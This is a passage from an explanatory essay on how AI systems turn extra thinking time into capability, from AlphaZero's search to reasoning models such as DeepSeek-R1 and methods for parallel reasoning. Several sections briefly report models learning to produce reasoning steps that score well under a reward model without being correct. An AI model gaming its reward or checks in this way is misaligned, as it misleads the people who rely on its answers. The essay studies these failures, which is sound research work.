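$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here *v* is the value the network predicted and *z* is the actual result, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. The search assigned move *a* probability π<sub>*a*</sub>, and the network assigned it *p*<sub>*a*</sub>. The last term, scaled by a constant *c*, keeps the weights θ from becoming too large. This *c* is separate from the constant in the search formula.

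AlphaZero's chess network learned from 44 million games in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating the games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then gave AlphaZero and Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, one minute per move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and lost none. A pass through AlphaZero's network takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's evaluation did, so the comparison isn't one of equal computing power. But AlphaZero's better judgement let it win while examining almost 900 times fewer positions.

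Training can replace much of the search. AlphaGo Zero's network, choosing each move in a single pass without search, was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had five seconds per move and 176 graphics processors. DeepMind published the two results less than two years apart.

Researchers have since trained chess networks to play without tree search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained one with 270 million weights. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 on the website Lichess and calls this grandmaster level. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a program that uses search into a network that plays without it.

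The blitz rating probably overstates the network's strength. Blitz players have only a few minutes for a whole game, so they have little time to look ahead. In the tests for *CHSM8*, which used Stockfish as the opponent, the same network had a rating of 2,505. The network also learned to judge the value of moves, so it has to compare the legal moves before choosing one. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* counts networks of that kind as searching one half-move ahead.

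Still, the network took 23 milliseconds per move, so a player who takes three seconds is about 130 times slower. In the same tests, the network was about 500 points stronger than ChessLFM with search, which took 33 times as long.

Several later networks learned from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, one of Leela's networks, plays at grandmaster level using a single pass through the network for each move. In the study, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2,100, but beating a strong amateur is weak evidence for the grandmaster claim.

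*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that copying a search may not be the best way to train a network that will play without one. For example, a sacrifice might be the best move for a program that can calculate the ten accurate moves needed afterwards, but a mistake for a network that is likely to get one of them wrong. The paper trains such networks by having them play games without search. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* instead trains a network to predict future moves as part of choosing the next one. This network was rated 653 points higher than one trained only to choose a move, and 542 points higher than that same move-only network when it searched with 100 simulations.

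Search remains useful even with these better networks. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a network distilled from Leela, with 191 million weights, also made the full program stronger when the developers used it in the search. Versions with the new type of network won several elite computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. A better network lets a program play equally well in less time or play better in the same time, and in tournaments developers choose the second.

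### What other work lacks

AlphaGo Zero's search depends on predicting exactly what each move will do. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues say their program requires perfect knowledge of the rules, and they describe the method as most directly suited to games where nothing is hidden and one side's gain is the other's loss. A lawyer can't work out every reply to a proposed contract this way, because the other side may have priorities and information that the lawyer doesn't know about.

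DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules, and it performed about as well as earlier programs in Go, chess and shogi. But it could still play as many practice games as it needed, and each one ended with a clear result.

Simulations are also unusually fast in games. AlphaGo Zero could run 1,600 in 0.4 seconds. If a language model had to write 500 tokens for each simulation, at 60 tokens a second, running 1,600 in sequence would take 3.7 hours. If each simulation required a ten-minute software test, it would take 11 days. A search over pieces of text would therefore have to use far fewer simulations or run many at once.

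Language models that reason in words have not reproduced what these programs do, even in chess. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known model that had reached competition level this way.

The clear winner at the end of every game helps with training as well as search, because it corrects the network's wrong judgements and so keeps the program from simply learning its own mistakes. A mathematical proof that a computer can check offers something similar. A business plan or a medical treatment may take years to show whether it was a good choice, and even then the result may depend partly on luck. AlphaZero could turn slow play into fast play within hours because it had 44 million finished games to learn from, far more than the number of business plans any company could try.

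## How do language models turn thinking time into capability?

A language model uses extra time to write more text before it answers, much as a chess program uses it to examine more positions. Researchers first tried to make good use of this time by copying tree search from games, with a separate program choosing which pieces of text the model should continue. Since 2024, developers have mostly trained models to try ideas, check them and start again within one long chain of thought.

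### Why writing out the steps helps

A forward pass runs through the same number of layers however hard the question is. Suppose a problem says to start with 3, square it, keep the last three digits, and repeat, which gives 3, 9, 81, 561, 721, 841 and so on. A model with 80 layers would have to fit two hundred squarings into those layers to give the two-hundredth number straight away. If it writes down each number as it goes, it has to do only one squaring at a time, because each number it writes goes back in at the first layer. A 500-token chain of thought takes the calculation through 500 × 80 = 40,000 layers in sequence.

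Numbers this small allow shortcuts, but computer scientists believe that the general version of the problem has none. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies problems by the circuits of simple logic gates that would solve them. It proves that a model with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve if it answers directly. It also proves that if the same model first writes *T* tokens of reasoning, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can.

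They also trained small models on four tasks. One, adding numbers and taking the remainder, is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer is enough for its simplest form. The others were repeated squaring, tracking a set of objects through a series of rearrangements, and computing the output of a network of logic gates. For these three tasks, models needed only a few layers with a chain of thought, but without one they needed many more or failed.

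*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, and much more if it grows in proportion to the problem's length. Twice as many squarings need about twice as many written steps, and so take about twice as long.

These results concern what a model could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. They also depend partly on unproven conjectures about which problems have no shortcut. But they explain why this kind of reasoning takes time. The extra steps are useful because each one builds on the last, which is also why a provider can't use more chips to run them all at once.

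### Tree of Thoughts

A model that writes one chain of thought commits itself early. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tried to fix this with a program that made GPT-4 consider several continuations at each step. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program worked as follows:

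1. **Propose.** It asked GPT-4 for possible first equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. **Score.** For each proposal, it asked GPT-4 whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. GPT-4 answered "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program asked three times to reduce the effect of mistakes.
3. **Keep.** It kept the five best proposals and dropped the rest.
4. **Repeat.** It asked for the next equation from each of the five, until one number was left. Here 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 complete the solution.

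They ran it on 100 fairly hard puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 7.3% |
| GPT-4, one chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought, using the correct answer to choose | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one proposal per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the ordinary chains of thought had already gone wrong at the first equation, after which nothing they wrote could rescue them.

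Tree of Thoughts generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, roughly 82 times as many as a single ordinary chain, which averaged 67 (a hundred chains came to 6,700). At GPT-4's April 2023 speed of 8 tokens a second, that is more than 11 minutes instead of 8 seconds. But the work didn't all have to happen in sequence. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts about 70 positions per puzzle and four calls to the model for each. A provider that ran the calls at each stage in parallel would need only about six rounds, three to propose and three to score.

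A simple program could solve these puzzles far faster. According to *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), four numbers allow nearly 13,000 expressions, which a computer could check in well under a second. The puzzles are useful only for testing whether search helps a language model.

For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a tree search that backtracks. It filled in the most promising word, then the next, until some clue had no possible answer, and then returned to the previous grid and tried something else. It got 60% of the words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without backtracking it got 20% of the words right, and a chain of thought got under 16%. GPT-4, which scored the grids, sometimes rejected correct ones because it didn't recognise an obsolete word.

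Search also needs a good model to propose the steps. On the Game of 24, the success rate was 19% when the older GPT-3.5 both proposed and scored the steps. It rose to 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 scored, but only to 31% when the roles were reversed.

Researchers still use this method. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), a general system for running chains, trees and graphs of reasoning, includes this method and the Game of 24 among its examples.

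### Search with a model that scores each step

Asking a model to judge its own progress is not very reliable, so other researchers trained a separate model to do it. This process reward model scores each step of a solution by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained one without human labels by having a language model complete partial solutions many times. For example, if 12 of 16 completions from a step reach the right answer, that step should score about 0.75.

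They compared three ways to use the scores on school competition mathematics, with a version of Google's PaLM 2:

- Best-of-*N* writes *N* complete solutions independently and uses the scores to choose an answer.
- Beam search works step by step. With a budget of 16 and a width of four, it writes 16 first steps, keeps the best four, writes four continuations of each, and so on.
- Lookahead search also writes a few steps further ahead before scoring each candidate, as a chess program would.

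Lookahead search is the closest of the three to the methods used in chess and Go, and it generally did worst for the same amount of computation. Beam search did best with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-*N*. On easy questions, extra beam search made the answers worse. The likely reason is that a stronger search is also better at finding text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Some of the winning solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

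On harder questions, beam search was consistently better than best-of-*N*, except on the hardest fifth, where no method made much progress. Snell and colleagues could match best-of-*N* with up to four times less computation by choosing the method to suit each question's difficulty. But they judged difficulty by having the model attempt each question 2,048 times, and they didn't count that computation.

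### More thinking or a larger model?

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use it to train a larger model or to let a smaller one think for longer. Snell and colleagues compared their model with one that had about 14 times as many weights and answered without extra thinking. To make the total computation equal, the smaller model could multiply the computation it spent on answers by

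$$M + 3\,(M-1)\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}.$$

*M* is the ratio of the models' sizes, here 14, and the fraction is the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime. If the model will write only 0.16 tokens for each training token, the smaller one can use about 258 times as much computation per question. If it will write 22, the saving on training matters much less, and the figure falls to 16.

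Extra thinking generally worked better than a larger model on easy and medium questions, or when the model wouldn't be used much. The larger model did better on hard questions and under heavy use. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported that a model with 7 billion weights, using a suitable search, beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of mathematics problems. The small model had help from a separate model that scored its attempts.

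Two methods that use equal computation can take different amounts of time. By the square-root rule, a model with 14 times as many weights takes about 3.7 times as long to write each token. A small model that made 258 attempts one after another would take nearly 70 times as long as the large model answering once, but if it made them all at once, it would finish first. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) criticises research in this area for seeking the best use of computation rather than the best performance of the whole system.

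Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for Epoch AI, had already estimated how much thinking could replace how much training. They looked at several methods, including tree search in Hex and repeated attempts at programming problems, and expected exchange rates of roughly this size:

| Kind of task | Extra computation per answer | Training computation saved |
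|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need reasoning in sequence or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and harmless failures | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row applies almost only to programming problems with automatic tests and formal mathematical proofs, and most of its extra computation consists of separate attempts that can run in parallel. The second row matters more for early human-level systems. Suppose such a system would need a minute per answer if fully trained, but its developer had only a hundredth of the necessary training compute. If the extra work all had to happen in sequence, each answer would take between 1 hour 40 minutes and nearly 17 hours. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested that developers might reach human-level AI with much less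 training by using more computation per answer.

Their estimates are rough, and they had no measurement of how much capability chain of thought gains from extra thinking time. They also expected widely used models to do little extra thinking, because companies want to keep the cost of each answer down. They thought the slower, more capable versions would serve a few customers or the companies' own researchers. Just over a year later, OpenAI put a reasoning model in ChatGPT.

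Data from later models fit the first row fairly well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, compares how many tokens models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. That is about 14 times fewer tokens, although MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* states that ten times more thinking often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more training.

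If developers split the extra computation evenly between size and data, the better-trained models in MIRI's comparison would be about three times larger and would take 1.8 times as long to write each token. The less well-trained models would still be about eight times slower overall if they had to write all their tokens in sequence.

### Learning to reason at length

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* says the company trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model's results improved steadily both with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI reported that o1 would place among the top 500 American students in a qualifying contest for the national mathematics olympiad. But ARC Prize, which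 runs a competition based on abstract visual puzzles, found only modest scores for the first version.

OpenAI described its method only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each. A program rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning in the right place, but no person or model judged the reasoning itself.

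Training then compared each answer with the others to the same question. An answer with reward *r* got the score

$$A = \frac{r - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

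DeepSeek did not reward its model for long answers, but the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training because longer ones were more often right. The model began to check its work, go back and try other approaches. While solving one equation, it squared both sides, then later wrote "Wait" and started over. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training, so the old maximum had probably limited the model's performance.

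The output of this model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek made the final R1 by adding examples of readable reasoning and more training on ordinary tasks. On a collection of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, a model without this kind of training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. At 60 tokens a second, R1 would take about two and a half minutes per problem and GPT-4o about 12 seconds.

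R1 can return to an earlier idea, as Tree of Thoughts does, but it writes all its reasoning in one text. It has to finish one attempt before starting the next, while Tree of Thoughts can write and score several branches at once. Developers therefore gained a better way of reasoning but lost some of the ability to speed it up with more chips.

### Why tree search did not work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It had the model break its answers into steps, used a second model to estimate the value of each partial answer, and trained both models on what the search found. DeepSeek gives two main reasons why this approach failed when it tried to scale it up.

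Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each position. The model then tended to settle on a mediocre line of reasoning and miss better ones. The value model was also hard to train because it's difficult to judge how promising a partial solution is. As a result, DeepSeek couldn't get its models to improve each other the way AlphaZero's search and network did.

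DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models. Researchers have to decide what counts as a step, and then whether each step is right. Models judged steps unreliably, and people were too slow for the amount of data involved. The language model also learned to write steps that scored well without being right, as in the beam-search experiment. DeepSeek warned that its failures did not prove that either method was hopeless. Tree search could still improve a finished model's answers if a good value model guided it, but DeepSeek had not managed to keep improving a model by training it on its own searches.

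Other researchers have had more success with search during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find solutions for the model to learn from. Each step of the tree is up to 256 tokens of text, and a whole solution can have up to 16,384 tokens, so a path has at most 64 steps. Steps of 512 or 1,024 tokens left fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution. The search slows training, but the user doesn't have to wait for it.

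Explicit search also remains useful in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example. Exact checking avoids the problem that DeepSeek and Snell's group had, because a wrong proof can't score well by looking right.

### What a thousandfold increase costs

OpenAI's chart of o1's results puts thinking time on a logarithmic scale, where each equal distance stands for multiplying the time by the same amount. If the scores lie roughly on a straight line, then

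$$\text{score} = a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens}),$$

and every gain of *b* points takes ten times as many tokens. Three such gains take a thousand times as many. For a model that starts with 1,000 tokens of reasoning:

| Gains of *b* points | Tokens in sequence | Time at 60 a second | Time at 750 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 17 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.8 minutes | 13 seconds |
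| 2 | 100,000 | 28 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 4.6 hours | 22 minutes |

On a job that takes an expert an hour, this model would be more than 200 times faster than the expert before the first gain and about twice as fast after the second. After the third, it would take nearly five times as long as the expert, unless it ran on the fastest hardware. The speed of early human-level systems therefore depends heavily on how many of these gains they still need after training.

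Many developers now offer a choice of effort setting, which moves a model along such a line. A higher setting gives a better answer but takes longer. How much better depends on *b*, which differs by model and task. If a tenfold increase in reasoning adds 20 percentage points to a model's score, a customer may well want to wait. If it adds only two, the high setting mostly makes the model slower, with little improvement in its answers.

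The line can't safely be extended very far, because scores can't go above 100% and, as MIRI notes, extra thinking can replace only a limited amount of training. The longest answer that DeepSeek allowed in training would take about 18 minutes to write at 60 tokens a second, so R1's results are little evidence of what days of reasoning would achieve. If Forethought's rate held over the whole range, a thousand times more thinking would be equivalent to between 32 and 1,000 times more training. At 1,000 times, the slow system would be a real alternative to a very expensive training run, but at 32 times, a developer might do better to wait and train a stronger model.

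### Where longer reasoning does not help

More reasoning helps most when the model already knows the relevant facts and has to work out what follows from them. Yao and colleagues found that Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score on a set of school arithmetic problems from 86% to 90%, but raised it only from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of questions that depend on general knowledge. They attributed the small gain on StrategyQA to missing facts, which a model can't supply by thinking for longer.

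The difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share the same base model, is similarly uneven:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

R1's score doubled in competition mathematics but rose by only about a sixth in software repair, which is much closer to what people do at work. R1 was also slightly worse at following instructions. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not have caused every change. But these results make it risky to assume that long reasoning will bring a model to expert level in other jobs just because it does in mathematics.

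Longer reasoning can also spoil a correct answer. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its own solutions, using examples in which several wrong answers led up to a correct one. On average, its answers improved with each revision, even well beyond the four it had seen in training. But about 38% of its correct answers became wrong at the next revision, because every earlier answer in its training examples had been wrong. Choosing the best answer from the whole series, by a vote or with a scoring model, made up for much of this. The system then spends some of the waiting time on revisions it discards.

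Weak models may not be able to use the extra length at all. When DeepSeek tried its training method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, the answers became longer but more repetitive, and accuracy on AIME did not improve meaningfully. The method began to work with a model of 32 billion weights. Larger models can also get stuck on a wrong line of thought. DeepSeek found that R1 sometimes followed one to the end of a long chain, and that a fresh attempt often succeeded.

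A developer can't turn every model into an expert by letting it think for a month, because many models would stop improving or start repeating themselves long before that. The first system to reach human level by reasoning at length would probably already be close to that level with much shorter reasoning. This makes extremely slow systems somewhat less likely.

### Getting the same result with less thinking

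Distillation is one way to make a slow system faster. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 examples that it had produced with R1. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. Another with 7 billion weights scored 55.5%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. By the square-root rule, the 7-billion model would write about twice as fast as the 32-billion one.

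These smaller models still write out their reasoning, so distillation made each token faster to generate but didn't necessarily reduce the number of tokens. AlphaZero's training went further by teaching the network to approximate the result of a search in a single forward pass. Snell and colleagues hoped that developers would do something similar with language models, training them on the results of longer thinking so that each round starts from a better model.

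The proof by Li and colleagues suggests a limit to this. If a problem needs thousands of steps in sequence, training can't fit them all into one pass through 80 layers. A model can still learn to skip steps it doesn't need, as an experienced accountant no longer writes out every subtraction. Nobody knows how much of a typical chain of thought is necessary and how much is padding or dead ends.

Developers can also match the effort to the problem. R1 already does this to some extent, using fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1, under 7,000 for the simpler competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. DeepSeek expected that a model trained explicitly to budget its tokens would distinguish more sharply between easy and hard problems. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is part of a growing body of research on this problem,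 which also includes systems that send each question to a suitable model.

Suppose 80 of 100 questions need 1,000 tokens each and the other 20 need 20,000 each. A system that spends 20,000 tokens on every question writes 2 million in total. A system that spends only what each question needs writes 480,000, about a quarter as many. It answers the easy questions 20 times sooner, but the hard ones take as long as before. The work that separates an expert from a beginner is mostly hard, so this saving speeds up a human-level system less than the average suggests.

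There is little evidence on how quickly the number of tokens needed for a fixed score is falling, although the rate matters a great deal. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, given earlier, show that it used 22% fewer tokens than the previous version and scored higher. If each new version made the same cut, a tenfold reduction would take about nine versions. The number needed for a fixed score is probably falling faster than that, because some of the improvement went into the higher score.

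MIRI's comparison suggests a much larger effect, with each tenfold increase in training compute reducing the tokens needed for the same score 14-fold. If a developer took two years to increase its training compute tenfold, the tokens needed would halve about every six months. A system that initially took 14 times as long as a person would match the person's speed within those two years, even on the same chips. But GPQA Diamond questions have short, definite answers, and the reduction could be much slower for work where more of the reasoning is necessary.

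## How much of the extra thinking can be done in parallel?

Training can shorten the reasoning a problem needs. A developer can also get an answer sooner by splitting the work among many copies of the model, but the time this saves depends on how many steps need the results of earlier ones.

### Depth and width

Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps. At each step it writes 20 candidates, and a scoring model picks the best one to continue from. The model writes 10 × 20 = 200 candidates in total, but only the ten steps have to come one after another, because the 20 candidates for a step don't depend on each other.

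If each candidate is 500 tokens long and the model writes 60 tokens a second, a candidate takes 8.3 seconds. Allow another two seconds for the scoring at each step. The time for the whole search is then

$$\text{depth} \times \left(\left\lceil \frac{\text{width}}{\text{copies}} \right\rceil \times 8.3 + 2\right) \text{ seconds},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a depth of 10 and a width of 20, this gives:

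| Copies of the model | Candidates each copy writes per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 28 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 1 | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| 200 | 1 or none | 1 minute 43 seconds |

Writing ten steps without any search would take 83 seconds. With 20 copies, the search therefore needs 20 times as much computation but only about a quarter more time. Using more than 20 copies saves no further time. In practice each step takes a little longer, because the scoring model has to wait for the longest candidate.

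### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to use many copies is repeated sampling, in which each copy attempts the whole problem on its own. The software adds some randomness to the choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. If each attempt has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 250. If it solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 2.5%.

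In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on five sets of problems. Models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four of the sets, which covered mathematics and programming, and 250 at each problem in the fifth, SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs. Each attempt at a bug was a complete session in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, used software tools to explore and edit the files. In effect, 250 agents worked on each bug without communicating.

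A single attempt fixed 15.9% of the faults. With 250 attempts, at least one succeeded on 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. The success rate rose by an average of five percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. The model could fix some faults easily and others almost never. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more computation. It concludes that systems will have to spend more computation on each answer to keep improving.

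Repeated sampling can still solve more problems for less money than single attempts with another model. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt per fault solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Recognising the right answer

These attempts are useful only if a verifier, which is a program or model, can tell which one succeeded. For formal proofs, the verifier is a proof checker. For the software faults, it was each project's own tests, but an engineer who has just discovered a fault may not have a test for it yet.

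Without an exact verifier, developers mostly use either majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, or best-of-*n* selection, which picks the attempt that a scoring model rates highest.

Voting and scoring both did poorly when Brown and colleagues tried them on competition mathematics with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or scoring rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

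Voting stalls because extra attempts don't help when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, either answer could win a vote over ten attempts, but the wrong one is almost certain to win over a thousand. Scoring has a different weakness, since every extra attempt can produce a wrong answer that looks right.

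This weakens Gwern's suggestion in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that ten copies of a model, plus one more to pick the best answer, might match a model about ten times bigger. By the square-root rule, the bigger model would take about three times as long to write each token, so the ten small copies would save time. But they would match it only if the eleventh copy could recognise the best answer and the ten answers weren't nearly the same. Gwern acknowledges the second problem and suggests training models to produce more varied answers.

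Checking the results also takes time. Software tests can often run in parallel, but a lawyer who has to spend 20 minutes on each of 250 draft contracts needs about 83 hours to choose one.

### Why tree search is harder to share out

In Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to choose its path. In the earlier example with three moves, move B scored 0.288 and move A scored 0.274. If four workers choose at the same moment, all four choose B and follow the same path to the same new position. The network always gives the same value for the same position, so three of the four evaluations are wasted.

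Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Watch the Unobserved*, reduced this waste by counting each simulation as soon as it starts instead of when it finishes. Applied to the example, this works as follows:

1. The first worker chooses B. Counting that visit lowers B's score to 0.277.
2. B is still just ahead, so the second worker chooses it too, and its score falls to 0.268.
3. The third worker chooses A.

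A system that used this method to predict how many players would pass each level of a mobile game ran 16 times faster. AlphaGo and most other Go programs have used a similar technique called virtual loss. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes it as temporarily adding a fixed number of visits to the moves on a path that a worker is exploring.

These methods spread the workers out, but they can't give a worker the results of simulations that haven't finished. If the first simulation of B returns −0.54, a sequential search goes back to A, but in the parallel search the second worker is already simulating B. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2020) note in *On Effective Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that parallel searches generally do worse than sequential ones when the number of simulations is fairly small. With well-designed methods, the gap shrinks as the number grows.

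The loss from searching in parallel can be modest. In a forum post, *Hmm.. 1 thread is better than 2 threads with Lc0*, a user of the Leela chess program reported 1,000 games it played against itself, with one search thread on one side and two on the other. Both sides examined about the same number of positions a second, but the single-threaded side was 19 rating points stronger, with a margin of error of 16. A 19-point lead means an expected score of about 53%.

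Workers can avoid waiting for each other by searching separate trees, but then they repeat much of the same work. *A New Method for Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) cites a Go program that played better with four to eight threads sharing one tree than with separate trees on 64 processor cores.

Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, still call running this kind of search in parallel "a major challenge". In their method, workers choose paths independently and partly at random, and the program merges duplicates before updating the tree. In timing tests on a small Go board with up to 64 paths at once, it slowed down much less than comparable versions of the older methods, whose workers ended up choosing their paths one after another.

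### Splitting up a chain of thought

A reasoning model normally writes one long text, but researchers have begun to train models to divide it. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight model to write a short outline whenever part of a problem splits into independent tasks. The software then runs a separate copy of the model on each task. The copies write at the same time without seeing each other's text, and the model continues from the combined result. Training rewarded right answers and added a small bonus if splitting the work had shortened the longest chain.

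On six sets of mathematics problems, it averaged 71.9%, compared with 72.2% for an ordinary reasoning model of the same size. On five of the six sets, the number of tokens written in sequence fell by a factor of 1.14 to 1.53. These factors count only tokens, so they leave out any delay in starting and joining the copies.

In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier systems missed most of the reasoning that could run in parallel. Those systems split problems into subtasks that all contribute to the answer, but much of a model's reasoning consists of trials, such as testing three possible approaches to see which works. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, trials made up 65.5% of the steps in DeepSeek-V4's reasoning that could run in parallel. Parason sends both kinds of work to separate copies of the model. It was about 1.7 times faster on average, with accuracy close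 to that of ordinary reasoning.

These speedups are small because much of each chain still has to run in sequence. If a fraction *f* of the work can be divided evenly among *N* copies, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/N}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, the share of the work that can't be divided limits the speedup from running more copies. If 40% of the work can be divided, four copies finish it 1.43 times as fast as one, and an unlimited number only 1.67 times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires at least 90% of the work to be divisible.

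Parallel reasoning helps more when time is short. Zhang and colleagues report that Parason performed as well with a limit of 2,000 tokens written in sequence as it did with a limit of 8,000.

Both studies used mathematics problems. A large software project may have more work that a team of agents can divide, but the same law applies. Suppose one agent would spend an hour planning a project, an hour on each of eight separate parts and an hour putting them together. Eight agents could finish in three hours instead of ten. If the parts didn't fit and needed two more hours of repairs, the team would take five hours and be only twice as fast as one agent.

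### Problems that need many steps in sequence

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that more parallel computation alone will not be enough for many important problems. They use Sudoku as an example. Several people could fill in different squares of a set of easy puzzles at the same time, but extra people would have little to do on a single hard puzzle, because each square depends on others.

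A system called Rule 110 gives a more exact example. It starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules set each cell in the next row according to the three nearest cells above it. With 2,000 workers, one per cell, a whole row takes a single step. But the workers need each row to calculate the next, so reaching row 1,000 takes about 1,000 steps. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that no method using a reasonable number of workers can avoid most of these steps in every case.

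The same is true of predicting where a large number of colliding balls will end up. The need for sequential steps also limits diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the usual conjecture holds, a diffusion model whose underlying network has a fixed number of layers can't solve inherently sequential problems in general, however many times it refines the passage. Such a model might write quickly but be poor at the long reasoning that hard problems require.

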